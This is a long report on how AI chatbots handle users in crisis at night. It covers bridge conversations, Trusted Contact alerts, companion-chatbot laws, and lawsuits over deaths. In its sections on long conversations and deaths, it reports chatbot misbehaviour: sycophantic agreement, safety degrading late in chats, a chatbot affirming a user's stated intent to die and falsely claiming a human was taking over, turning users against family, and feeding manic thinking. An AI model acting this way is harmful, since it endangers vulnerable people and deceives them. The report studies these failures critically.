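Ajmani and colleagues explain this reluctance with the stages of change model, from research on behaviour change. In the contemplation stage, a person knows that something is wrong but isn't ready to act. In the preparation stage, they become more able and willing to act, and in the action stage they act. Someone who types to a chatbot in a crisis already wants some help, which puts them in contemplation. To use a helpline card, they would have to skip preparation and go straight to phoning a stranger.

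A bridge conversation is meant to prepare someone to take the next step. One advocate Ajmani and colleagues interviewed had designed an online quiz for people who were thinking about a test for sexually transmitted infections but weren't ready to book one. Each question taught them something about testing, and the result directed them to a clinic. She had to work out which questions would move these people to take the next step.

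Suppose a woman tells a chatbot at 3 a.m. that she can't cope, and says when asked that she isn't thinking about suicide. The conversation might then go through these steps:

1. **Name one person.** "Reach out to loved ones" gives her nothing to do. Going through the people in her life might lead to her sister, who was kind to her after her divorce.
2. **Deal with what is stopping her.** She doesn't want to wake her sister or worry her. The chatbot could ask what she would want if her sister were the one awake.
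3. **Rehearse the words.** Together they write a short message: "I've had a terrible night. Can you ring me when you're up?"
4. **Plan the morning.** Her sister gets up at 6:30, so she will send it then. The chatbot asks how she will get through the next three hours and what would make her call someone sooner.

This suits the night better than most alternatives. The woman can decide to tell her sister while her sister is asleep, and she does the hardest part, finding the words, before morning, when the urgency may have faded. If she isn't ready to tell anyone, a breathing exercise or another way to calm down can still count as preparation.

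Ajmani and colleagues also suggest borrowing from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change instead of arguing with them. That could help with people who fear being a burden, since being told otherwise rarely convinces them.

The obvious objection is that this takes time, which a person in immediate danger doesn't have. A chatbot that spends 20 minutes discussing whom to text may delay the call that would have helped. The discussion also gives the person a reason to keep talking to the chatbot, which gets steadily better at giving the support they are supposed to seek from a friend.

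Ajmani and colleagues accept much of this. They want helpline referrals to remain available, say bridging may be unsuitable when someone needs immediate escalation, and call for research on how to recognise those cases. They also want chatbots to notice when someone returns with repeated crises while avoiding people, and to steer them towards wider support. In their view, developers should judge a bridge by whether the person moves on to human help.

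That leaves the hardest decision, who can safely wait until morning, to systems that are weakest at judging ambiguous and intermediate risk. Koko's design offers a partial answer. Users who said they were very likely to use a crisis service went on without further questions, because the researchers thought it would be unethical to put anything in their way, and only reluctant users received extra information. A chatbot could similarly give the number first, ask whether the person will use it tonight, and talk through their reluctance only if the answer is no. Someone who wasn't going to call loses little by talking for ten more minutes, as long as the chatbot keeps checking whether the danger has grown.

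Nobody has yet tested a full bridge conversation against a helpline card. The closest evidence is the Koko trial, which tested a few sentences about people's worries but didn't have them rehearse a message to someone such as a sister.

### Connecting the user to a counsellor

A more direct route would be to have a trained counsellor take over the chat in the same window if the user agreed, perhaps after reading a summary so that the user didn't have to explain everything again. This would suit the many Koko users who just wanted to chat. Users also wouldn't have to leave one conversation and start another, which is the step where most referrals seem to fail.

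Gemini's one-touch access to a helpline comes fairly close, but the user still has to tap and wait for an answer. Zuromski and colleagues note that no research has examined whether more active ways of connecting young people to crisis services work better than giving them a phone number.

Staffing is the main difficulty, especially at night. As a rough illustration, if one in ten of the 1.35 million people a week who show signs of suicidal intent on ChatGPT accepted a transfer, and each conversation took half an hour, helplines would need 67,500 hours of counselling a week, or about 1,700 full-time counsellors. Existing helplines already struggle to fill night shifts, so an AI company that sent them this many people without paying for more staff would mostly lengthen the queue.

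### Alerts to parents

When ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress in a teenager, OpenAI can notify a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's. heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* traces the feature to safety measures that OpenAI introduced in September 2025, after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died sued the company.

Alerting a parent may be the escalation most likely to work at 3 a.m., because the parent is often asleep in the next room and could reach the child within a minute. But the parent has to notice the alert, and a teenager who uses an unlinked account isn't protected this way.

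Some teenagers are in distress because of their parents, and a message that wakes an angry father could put them in more danger. Zuromski and colleagues point out that researchers do not yet know how a chatbot should recognise such homes or encourage a young person to confide in a trusted adult.

### Trusted Contact

In May 2026, OpenAI extended alerts to adults, who choose for themselves whom to involve. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* and the original announcement describe the process:

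1. **The user opts in.** In the settings of a personal account, an adult names one other adult and gives an email address and, preferably, a phone number. Work and university accounts don't offer the feature.
2. **The contact accepts.** They have a week to do so and don't need a ChatGPT account. If they decline or don't reply, the user can choose someone else.
3. **Software flags a conversation.** It looks for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern.
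4. **ChatGPT tells the user.** It warns that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves. No reviewer reads the conversation unless the user has received this warning.
5. **People review it.** OpenAI aims for its trained reviewers to do this in under an hour.
6. **The contact receives an alert.** If the reviewers find a serious concern, a short message goes out by email, text, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app. It says that the user discussed suicide in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in. It contains no details or transcripts of the chat.

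If the software flags a conversation at 3 a.m. and the reviewers take the full hour, the alert arrives at 4 a.m. A contact whose phone is silenced might not read it until 7 a.m., four hours after the flag. OpenAI warns that a contact may not respond right away and that users shouldn't rely on the feature alone for safety. Each account can have only one contact, and the help pages mention no second alert or other fallback if the first alert goes unread.

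Many phones can let chosen callers through at night, but that setting would probably not help here, because the alert comes from OpenAI, not the user. A call from the user is more likely to ring. The warning in the fourth step may be the most useful part of the process at night, since it gives the user a chance to call before any human review. A friend several time zones away might also be a good choice, because they would be awake, even though they couldn't come in person.

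Human review prevents many needless alerts, and an hour is quick for a company with so many users. Review can be much faster on a small service. When Koko's software was unsure about a post, three trained moderators judged it, taking 77 seconds on average. But they were reading short posts, while OpenAI's reviewers may have to make sense of a long conversation before they alert a user's friend.

An alert also gives the friend a difficult job. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises them to start gently, listen, and ask plainly about suicide if they are worried. If they can't reach the person, they should try another way or ask someone else to check, and call the emergency services if they think the danger is immediate. A friend alerted at 4 a.m. must make that decision without knowing what the user wrote. Withholding the transcript protects the user's privacy, but the friend then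 can't tell whether the user had a passing dark thought or a suicide plan.

Relationships also change, and many of the crises in Ajmani's survey began with trouble involving someone close. A man who named his girlfriend as his contact in June might be in despair in October because she has left him, and the alert would go to her. He could change the contact in his settings, but few people would remember to do that during a break-up.

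### Who signs up for Trusted Contact

OpenAI hasn't published how many people have a trusted contact, how many alerts it has sent or what happened afterwards. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a spokesperson reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

The feature is also easy to miss. The NPR reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a prompt about it. A colleague who created a new account in September didn't see one either. When she asked ChatGPT about the feature by voice, it suggested that she was thinking of another app. The feature isn't available in voice conversations, though OpenAI says it is working on that. ChatGPT may suggest the feature to someone who types messages in distress, but the contact has up to a week to accept, so signing up at 3 a.m. is unlikely to bring help that night.

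Holly Wilcox told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. People who have had suicidal thoughts seem to want something similar. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention non-profit, held focus groups with members of its peer support groups. They liked the idea of choosing a contact in advance, while thinking clearly.

But those people already knew that talking to someone could help. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide believe that they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. She doubted that a chatbot could overcome this belief. The people who most need a contact may therefore be the least likely to name one. That would also make any study of the feature hard to interpret, since users with a trusted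 contact might be safer because they had someone to name, not because of the feature.

### Police, ambulances and privacy

Emergency services operate all night and can send someone to the door. For a person who is alone and in immediate danger, they may be the only help that works. But a chatbot company often doesn't know exactly where a user is. It may have only an old billing address or a rough location estimated from the internet connection.

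In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, to respect users' privacy. The following month its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. For adults, it is therefore mostly up to the user or the trusted contact, if there is one, to call an ambulance, and the contact may not know where the user is that night either.

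The case for calling emergency services is strongest when someone has described an immediate plan and then stopped replying, because protecting their privacy does them little good if they die. But fear of such calls also keeps people from seeking help. It was the second most common reason Koko's reluctant users gave, and Jaroszewski and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 40% of suicidal callers to crisis lines said fear of hospitalisation was a barrier to care.

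Koko addressed this fear by telling users that fewer than 1% of helpline calls lead to an emergency visit. That reassurance works only as long as it is true. If chatbots sent police whenever a detector flagged a user, many visits would be mistakes, and people would soon learn not to mention suicide, especially in countries where attempts are illegal. A company that calls the emergency services should at least have a person confirm the danger first and, where possible, tell the user what is about to happen.

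Privacy also matters when nobody calls the police. Ajmani and colleagues note that records of a crisis can affect a person's job prospects or access to benefits, and that a bridge conversation may collect more information and keep it longer than a refusal would. For example, to remind a woman about her sister the next day, the chatbot has to store what she said about her sister, her divorce and her terrible night. Ajmani and colleagues recommend that rules on chatbots limit what companies collect, ban them from training models on crisis conversations, restrict sharing and let users delete the records.

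Trusted Contact also gives OpenAI the name and email address of a friend who may never have used ChatGPT, before that friend has agreed to anything. OpenAI says it uses the information to run the feature, but that it may share information related to trusted contacts with authorities when required by law or necessary for safety.

### What the law requires

The first American laws on crisis protocols apply to companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. The table lists the main duties each law imposes, as originally enacted.

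| | California, SB 243 | New York, AI companion law |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis protocol | Prevent content about suicide and self-harm; refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service; publish the protocol | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm; refer the user to a crisis service |
| Reminders | For users known to be minors, at least every three hours: take a break, and this is not a human | For all users, at the start and at least every three hours: this is not a human |
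| Reports | Yearly from July 2027, including the number of crisis referrals | None |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more | State attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

Three hours is a long time to wait for a reminder at night. California's law wouldn't require a break reminder for a teenager who chats from 1 to 3:30 a.m., or for an adult who chats until dawn. An adult in New York who talked from 11 p.m. to 5 a.m. would be told three times that the chatbot isn't human. They presumably know this already, and the law doesn't require the chatbot to suggest that they stop.

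Whether these laws cover ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini depends on how courts read the definitions. California's law covers a system that gives human-like responses, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. It exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A general-purpose chatbot that remembers its users and comforts them at night fits the definition fairly well, and people use it for more than productivity.

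New York's definition is narrower. It covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A company could argue that its assistant does some of these things but wasn't designed to simulate a relationship, though that would be much harder to argue for Replika.

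Other states have followed with their own detection requirements. In August 2025, Illinois instead barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban affects therapy chatbots more than general-purpose ones, which companies don't usually advertise as therapy.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to young people. The following month, senators introduced the GUARD Act. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to tell every user that they are not human at the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes after that. Someone who talked from midnight to 3 a.m. would see that notice about six times as often as under New York's law, but the notice wouldn't connect them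 to anyone.

California's yearly reports will be the first official count of crisis referrals by companion chatbots. They will show how often chatbots gave referrals, but not how often users acted on them. A company could double its count by showing the referral card more readily, even if no more people called. The reports would be much more useful if they also included the hour of each referral and the number of users who went on to open a call or text. Neither addition would require the state to see any conversations.

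The European Union's AI Act requires companies to make clear that a user is dealing with an AI unless this is obvious, but it doesn't set out a crisis protocol or require breaks. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published much stricter draft rules for chatbots with human-like personalities. If a user explicitly threatened suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact, so companies would have to keep trained staff on duty through the night. The chatbot would also have to suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use.

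## Conversations that last all night, and the deaths linked to them

A conversation that begins at midnight can still be going at 4 a.m., hundreds of messages later, but most published tests of chatbots stop after a few messages. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. Its example was a chatbot that points to a helpline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, gives an answer that violates those safeguards.

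### Why replies can change over several hours

A language model's replies can change over a long conversation, even though it doesn't get tired or grow fond of anyone, because it generates each reply from what it and the user have already written. It also processes the company's standing instructions, which make up most of the text at the start. Suppose they run to 2,000 words, and the user and the chatbot together write 100 words a minute. After four hours the conversation is 24,000 words long, and the instructions are less than 8% of the total. A model doesn't weigh text by length alone, but a conversation this long can weaken the instructions' influence.

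The chatbot's earlier replies also act as examples. If the last 50 were affectionate and slangy and never challenged the user, the most natural next reply is another one like them. A plain question about safety would break the mood the user and chatbot have built up.

Agreement can also build up over a conversation. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like being agreed with. This encourages sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and going along with them. For example, a user might write that their family is better off not hearing from them, and the chatbot might say it understands why they need distance. The user then builds on that answer, and an hour later the chatbot would have to contradict itself to suggest calling home.

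Starting a new chat clears some of this, unless the chatbot remembers earlier ones. Memory can bring back a nickname, a grievance or a shared way of talking about death, so the conversation continues from the previous night's. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) notes that references to past conversations make it harder to keep safeguards consistent. Memory can also protect people, and ChatGPT's notes on earlier warning signs are meant to do this.

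Meanwhile, the user has been awake for longer and may have been drinking. At 4 a.m. they are probably less likely than at midnight to question a bad reply or put the phone down.

Long conversations would be riskier even if the model's error rate stayed constant. If each reply has a 1% chance of being seriously wrong, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 10% over ten replies and 87% over 200. This assumes that mistakes are independent. In practice, a bad reply stays in the conversation and makes another more likely, so mistakes may cluster.

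### What later fixes have achieved

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations, according to The Decoder. How reassuring this is depends on whether the company counted whole conversations or individual replies. If it counted conversations, a 95% rate means one in 20 failed. If it counted replies, a conversation with 20 dangerous moments would have a 64% chance of at least one failure, assuming failures are independent.

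Results from 2026 are mixed. The update that OpenAI described in May made safe responses more common in long conversations, but leading models still struggled in Mpathic's tests when danger emerged slowly.

The weakness that OpenAI described in 2025 has probably shrunk, but nobody seems to have published a test that resembles the worst nights, when an exhausted user keeps returning to the same subject over several hundred messages with a chatbot that remembers previous weeks. Companies could run such tests cheaply with simulated users. Until they do, and publish the failure rate by hour or by message, a good score over three messages is weak evidence of how a chatbot will respond after three hundred.

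### Three deaths

**Sophie Rottenberg**, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died in February 2025. NPR reports that she had complained of anxiety and disrupted sleep the previous autumn, while she was looking for work, and first used the word "depression" around Thanksgiving. Months after her death, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation on her laptop with ChatGPT, which had been playing a therapist named Harry.

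ChatGPT suggested that Rottenberg contact 988, but nobody knows whether she did. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. Rottenberg's parents chose not to sue, and Reiley has campaigned for changes to the industry instead. The account therefore doesn't come from a claim for damages, but no court has tested it either.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son harmful information and offered to draft a farewell note.

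In its court answer, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports two of its main arguments: that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts had recurred for several years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use. Metz reported for Bloomberg that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

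The 100 referrals can support either side. They show that ChatGPT didn't simply ignore the danger, but they also suggest that it detected the danger repeatedly while the conversations went on, and that repeating a referral wasn't working.

**Zane Shamblin**, a 23-year-old graduate in Texas, died in the early morning of 25 July 2025. The Lanier Law Firm's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for his parents, describes how his use of ChatGPT changed. He started using it for homework in October 2023. In January 2024 he mentioned overthinking, and it encouraged him to see a therapist. By late 2024 it was talking to him like a close friend, and the complaint alleges that it later turned him against his family. In July 2025 he told it that he was using AI apps from "11 am to 3 am" every day.

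Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera reviewed nearly 70 pages of his last exchange with ChatGPT for CNN, along with excerpts from thousands of earlier pages. The final conversation began just before midnight and lasted more than four and a half hours. He wrote that he intended to die. The chatbot sometimes suggested that he could change his mind, but mostly it affirmed him. Near the end, it wrote that a human was taking over, and shortly afterward it gave a helpline number for the first time. ChatGPT doesn't appear to have had a feature for handing conversations to a human, and when he had asked about the same message weeks earlier, it had replied that it couldn't do this.

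OpenAI told CNN that the situation was "incredibly heartbreaking" and that it was reviewing the lawsuit. It pointed to an October 2025 update meant to help ChatGPT recognise distress, calm conversations and guide people towards support.

This case doesn't quite fit OpenAI's explanation. In the company's example, the chatbot first gives a helpline and its safeguards weaken later. On Shamblin's last night, the safeguards failed early and the chatbot gave a helpline only late in the conversation, so the conversation's length can't be the whole cause. Memory may have carried over the tone of earlier conversations, or the model, GPT-4o, may have handled crises poorly from the first message. Strengthening safeguards only late in a conversation would not have helped for most of that night.

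### Where the lawsuits stand

The Raine and Shamblin cases are now part of one coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. The 3 February order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) coordinated 12 lawsuits and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. OpenAI supported coordination, and Adam Raine's father opposed it. The cases share questions about the same product, but one jury won't necessarily hear them all.

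*Shamblin v. OpenAI*, a summary by Tech Justice Law, one of the firms representing the Shamblins, describes them as the first plaintiffs to allege that OpenAI and Altman committed manslaughter. The allegation is part of a civil negligence claim, not a criminal charge. The Shamblins also want a court to make ChatGPT automatically end any conversation about suicide or self-harm, which would cut off people who are asking for help as well as those the chatbot is harming.

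By July 2026 there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that the number could soon reach 50 or more. The litigation could last for years, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). In one of the newer cases, covered in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death.

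Another case going ahead in federal court concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who also killed his mother. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a judge refused to make his estate wait for the related state case, which concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes Florida's suit in June 2026 and those of eight more attorneys general on 14 October. Their main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not. That claim depends largely on what the company told the public, so the states may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

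No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT contributed to any of these deaths.

### Sleep loss, mania and delusional belief

Mania is a state of abnormally high energy and mood, with racing thoughts, risky plans and sometimes delusions. People in it may sleep three hours and feel rested. In people with bipolar disorder, lost sleep can also bring on an episode. Mania and sleeplessness can therefore drive each other, and a chatbot could speed up the cycle:

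1. Someone stays up late because an idea excites them, and describes it to a chatbot.
2. The chatbot treats the idea as promising and offers to develop it. A friend would be asleep, or would sound doubtful.
3. The person stays up to continue, sleeps little and wakes with more energy and more ideas.
4. The next night's conversation begins from a grander version of the belief, which the chatbot may remember.

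Early mania makes people talkative and wakeful, so a sudden run of all-night chatbot conversations may be a symptom of mania rather than a cause. To tell which, researchers would need to know whether the sleep loss or the long conversations came first, preferably from a sleep tracker and message timestamps instead of memory.

*Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking and behaviour. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced lawsuits on behalf of Mariah Hill, who had longed to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Garrett Works, who had wanted a reliable source of information. Both say that months of conversation with ChatGPT left them with psychosis, from which they are recovering.

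These are legal claims. In their request to coordinate the cases, the plaintiffs' lawyers say all eight people in the original cases, including Adam Raine, had "AI-related delusional disorder." That isn't an established psychiatric diagnosis, and applying it to eight very different people makes it less informative about any of them.

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 630,000 people if there are 900 million users. The number would be large even if chatbots had never made anyone ill. About one in 200 people worldwide has bipolar disorder, which would mean 4.5 million users, not counting those with schizophrenia. If one in seven of those 4.5 million showed signs in a given week, they alone would account for OpenAI's figure. The estimate indicates how many vulnerable people a sycophantic chatbot could affect, but doesn't measure how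 many have been affected.

Lack of sleep may be one of the more useful warning signs because it is easy to ask about. THE Journal reports that in 2025 OpenAI planned to make ChatGPT better at noticing users who feel invincible after going without sleep. If a user writes at 4 a.m. that they haven't slept for two nights and have never thought so clearly, a chatbot has good reason to stop discussing their idea and ask about their lack of sleep.

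### What would show that a chatbot contributed

A chatbot contributed to a death if the person would probably have lived had it replied differently or not at all. Some kinds of evidence would suggest that it did. A man might have written to his brother that he was going to call, before a chatbot talked him out of it. Suicidal thoughts might have first appeared, or become much stronger, after particular replies. Someone might have acted on information that only the chatbot had given them. Messages to friends, medical records and diaries could help show when these changes happened.

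A transcript can show that a reply was dangerous, but not what the user did after reading it. It also leaves out events such as an argument at dinner or a change of medication, unless the user mentioned them. In Shamblin's case, the complaint says that his depression, his heavy use of AI and ChatGPT's friendlier style had all emerged by the end of 2024. He may have become depressed because of the conversations, or talked to ChatGPT so much because he was depressed, or both.

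Outsiders also rarely see the whole transcript. OpenAI told PolitiFact that the Raine complaint quotes selected passages that need more context. The company said it had given the court the full conversations under seal, so the public can't check either side's account of them.

Even with a complete transcript, researchers would have to compare the conversations of people who died with those of people who wrote similar things and lived. More than a million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and nearly all of them survive the week, though after a death dark remarks look like clear warnings. If certain replies were much more common before a death, that would be evidence against those replies. Engineers could also rerun an old conversation many times on the same model to learn whether a dangerous reply was typical or a rare accident, but this wouldn't show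 how the person would have responded to a better answer.

The last conversation before a death can be especially misleading, because a person who uses ChatGPT every day will probably also use it on the day they die, even if the chatbot had no effect on them.

### How many deaths coincidence would produce

Worldwide, roughly 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT had no effect on suicide risk and its 900 million weekly users died by suicide at that rate, about 90,000 of them would die this way each year, or 1,700 a week. All would have used ChatGPT within about a week of their deaths, and some would have talked to it about dying.

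Most of the lawsuits are American, so the American figure is more relevant. The lawyers who asked for coordination cited 67.7 million weekly users in the United States in August 2025. At a suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000, around 9,500 of them would die by suicide each year. This estimate is rough because users differ from the general population in age, health and income.

Two dozen lawsuits, or even 50, are therefore far too few to show whether ChatGPT has raised the number of suicides. Many families never see the conversations, and Rottenberg's parents learned about hers only because a friend asked to look at a laptop. If ChatGPT raised the risk by 2%, there would be about 190 extra deaths a year among its American users, and 1,800 worldwide. National statistics wouldn't reveal an increase that small, or an equally small decrease, because American suicides rise or fall by more than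 that for other reasons.

The fall in suicides among young Americans after the launch of 988 doesn't settle the question either. The period included ChatGPT's first two years, so chatbots evidently didn't raise youth suicide enough to cancel out that fall. But the period ended around December 2024, and the original eight lawsuits concern deaths and injuries from April 2025 onwards.

### Serious harm, or danger that was already there

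Evidence other than the number of deaths supports the argument for serious harm. OpenAI has admitted the weakness that the families describe. CNN found hours of encouragement in Shamblin's last conversation, and no clinician would defend replies like that to someone who had said he was about to die. The alleged pattern of turning a user away from his family is also worrying because other people are often the best protection available at night. Tech Justice Law says that Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old whose family sued in October 2026, had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death.

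However, several of these people were in danger before the chatbot became important to them. Adam Raine had described years of suicidal thoughts. Shamblin had considered suicide in high school, according to his parents' own complaint, and a doctor had prescribed him antidepressants in December 2024. The lack of a known history is also weak evidence that someone was not already at risk, since Rottenberg hid the depth of her distress from her therapist and everyone close to her. People in despair look for someone to talk to, and in 2025 many of them used ChatGPT for this.

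Both arguments can be right about the same person. Suppose that among 1,000 people in similar danger, 10 would normally die over some period, and that long conversations with a bad chatbot raise this to 12. All 12 were already at high risk, but two of them would have lived without those conversations. The transcripts may not show which two. On these numbers alone, there is a one in six chance that any given death would not have happened without the chatbot. A court would also look at the details of the case, and the chance could be far higher if the chatbot had talked the person out of calling for help.

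When a person was already at risk of suicide, it is harder to prove that a chatbot caused their death. But that risk is a poor defence of the chatbot's replies, because a bad answer matters most to someone already close to suicide. Strong evidence shows that ChatGPT gave some people in grave danger replies it should never have given. Some of them would plausibly have lived without those replies, though nobody can say how many.

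### Natural experiments and linked records

Better evidence would have to come from comparing what happened to many people, not from more transcripts of those who died. These are some of the comparisons researchers could make:

| Comparison | What it could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The night before a suicide attempt with the same person's earlier nights | Whether attempts follow unusually long conversations | Worse distress could cause both |
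| Nights when a chatbot is down with similar nights when it works | Whether helpline calls or emergency visits change | Outages are short, and people can switch to another chatbot |
| Users who receive a safety update early with those who receive it later | Whether the update reduces emergencies | Someone has to link accounts to health records |

Outages appeal to researchers because users don't choose when they happen, but a three-hour outage would involve too few deaths to measure any effect. At 9,500 deaths a year, about three would be expected among American users in that time. Researchers would have to count more common events, such as texts to helplines or visits to emergency departments. Even then, a rise in helpline texts could mean either that the chatbot had been calming people or that it had been keeping them away from a counsellor.

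Safety updates offer a better chance, because companies often release them in stages. If OpenAI chose at random which accounts received an update first, the groups should otherwise be alike, so any later difference in emergencies would probably be due to the update. Delaying a protection already known to save lives would be wrong, but a delay of a few weeks is easier to justify when nobody knows whether the change helps, or when the company is staging the release anyway.

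To find out what happened to those users, someone would have to link chatbot accounts to hospital and death records. An independent body could do this without giving the company anyone's medical file or researchers the conversations. The company would supply only a few facts about each account, such as the hours of use and the model version. With a year of records for all 67.7 million American users, researchers could probably detect a 10% change in suicide deaths, but a 2% change would be about the size of random variation. They would also miss people who use a chatbot without an account or under a false name.

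The lawsuits may reveal some of this information first. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect terabytes of electronic records and testimony from at least 20 OpenAI staff. Internal tests of long conversations would be particularly valuable because they could show what the company knew about the failure rate, and when. But a court can seal such records to protect users' privacy or a company's secrets, as happened with Adam Raine's conversations, and a settlement could keep them from becoming public at all.

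## Emotional reliance, and how a conversation should end

Most long nights with a chatbot leave a person no worse than tired the next day. Emotional reliance is a more common risk than serious harm from a single night. It is attachment to a chatbot that crowds out other people, activities or ways of coping. It builds up over weeks, as a person returns night after night and contacts other people less, and it can develop even if every reply is kind and safe.

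### How one good night becomes a habit

A woman lies awake after a break-up, tells a chatbot about it at 1 a.m. and feels calmer by 2. On the next bad night she opens the app sooner. Relief reinforces whatever she did just before it, so each night that ends well makes turning to the chatbot a little more automatic, and she gets less practice at calming down by herself.

If a woman in distress called a friend every night, the friend would eventually tire, which might push her to try something else. A chatbot doesn't tire, so it gives her no such push. Meanwhile, it gets harder to tell her friends about her distress, because after a month she would also have to explain why she had said nothing.

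*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which users of AI companions disclosed a problem, received support and came to depend on it. One man kept returning to a chatbot called Psychologist for advice about a girl he liked. Another participant felt sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else".

### Frequent use, helpful use and reliance

A nurse on night shifts might use a chatbot frequently, talking to it every night in March, and then forget about it in April. The conversations are useful if they help him sleep or help him tell his wife how bad work has become. He is becoming reliant if he stops confiding in his wife because he has already told the chatbot, or if he can't settle without it.

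*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) describes problematic use as use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their life. This is broader than emotional reliance, since someone could use a chatbot compulsively for work. Each kind of use needs its own measure, and all of the measures have weaknesses.

| What researchers want to know | How they measure it | Main weakness |
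|---|---|---|
| How often people use it | Minutes, messages or sessions | Can't tell the nurse's busy month from dependence |
| Whether it helps | Ratings, or mood before and after a chat | Misses effects that appear weeks later |
| Emotional dependence | Questions about needing the chatbot and feeling distress without it | People may not notice or admit it |
| Problematic use | Questions about lost control, hidden use and interference with tasks or sleep | Also counts using the chatbot to relieve anxiety |
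| Signs of reliance in messages | Software that looks for attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or duties | Can't see the user's life outside the chat |

OpenAI used the last method to estimate that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show heightened attachment. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) describes a questionnaire that asks whether people would feel sad and anxious about losing their connection with an AI.

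People's own sense of dependence doesn't always match these measures. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) disagreed, on average, with statements from existing dependence scales, and time spent was a poor guide to whether they saw themselves as dependent. Helpful use and reliance can also occur together. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research on "satisfied dependents", who report less loneliness but more problematic use.

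### Does loneliness lead to chatbots, or the reverse?

Lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot, so heavy users would be lonelier than average even if chatbots had no effect on them. This makes most of the evidence hard to interpret, including two studies that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in 2025.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used software to classify more than 3 million conversations for emotional content and surveyed 4,076 users. They concentrated on people who used ChatGPT's voice mode. Even among about 6,000 of the heaviest users, most rarely or never showed signs of emotional use, such as seeking support or expressing affection. A small number showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would hide this group. The logs couldn't show whether ChatGPT had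 led them to use it this way or something had gone wrong in their lives.

The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a trial in which 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their scores at the start.

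But participants chose how long to talk, so feeling lonely that month could have led them to talk longer. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't show what would have happened without one. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28, far less than a conversation that lasts until dawn.

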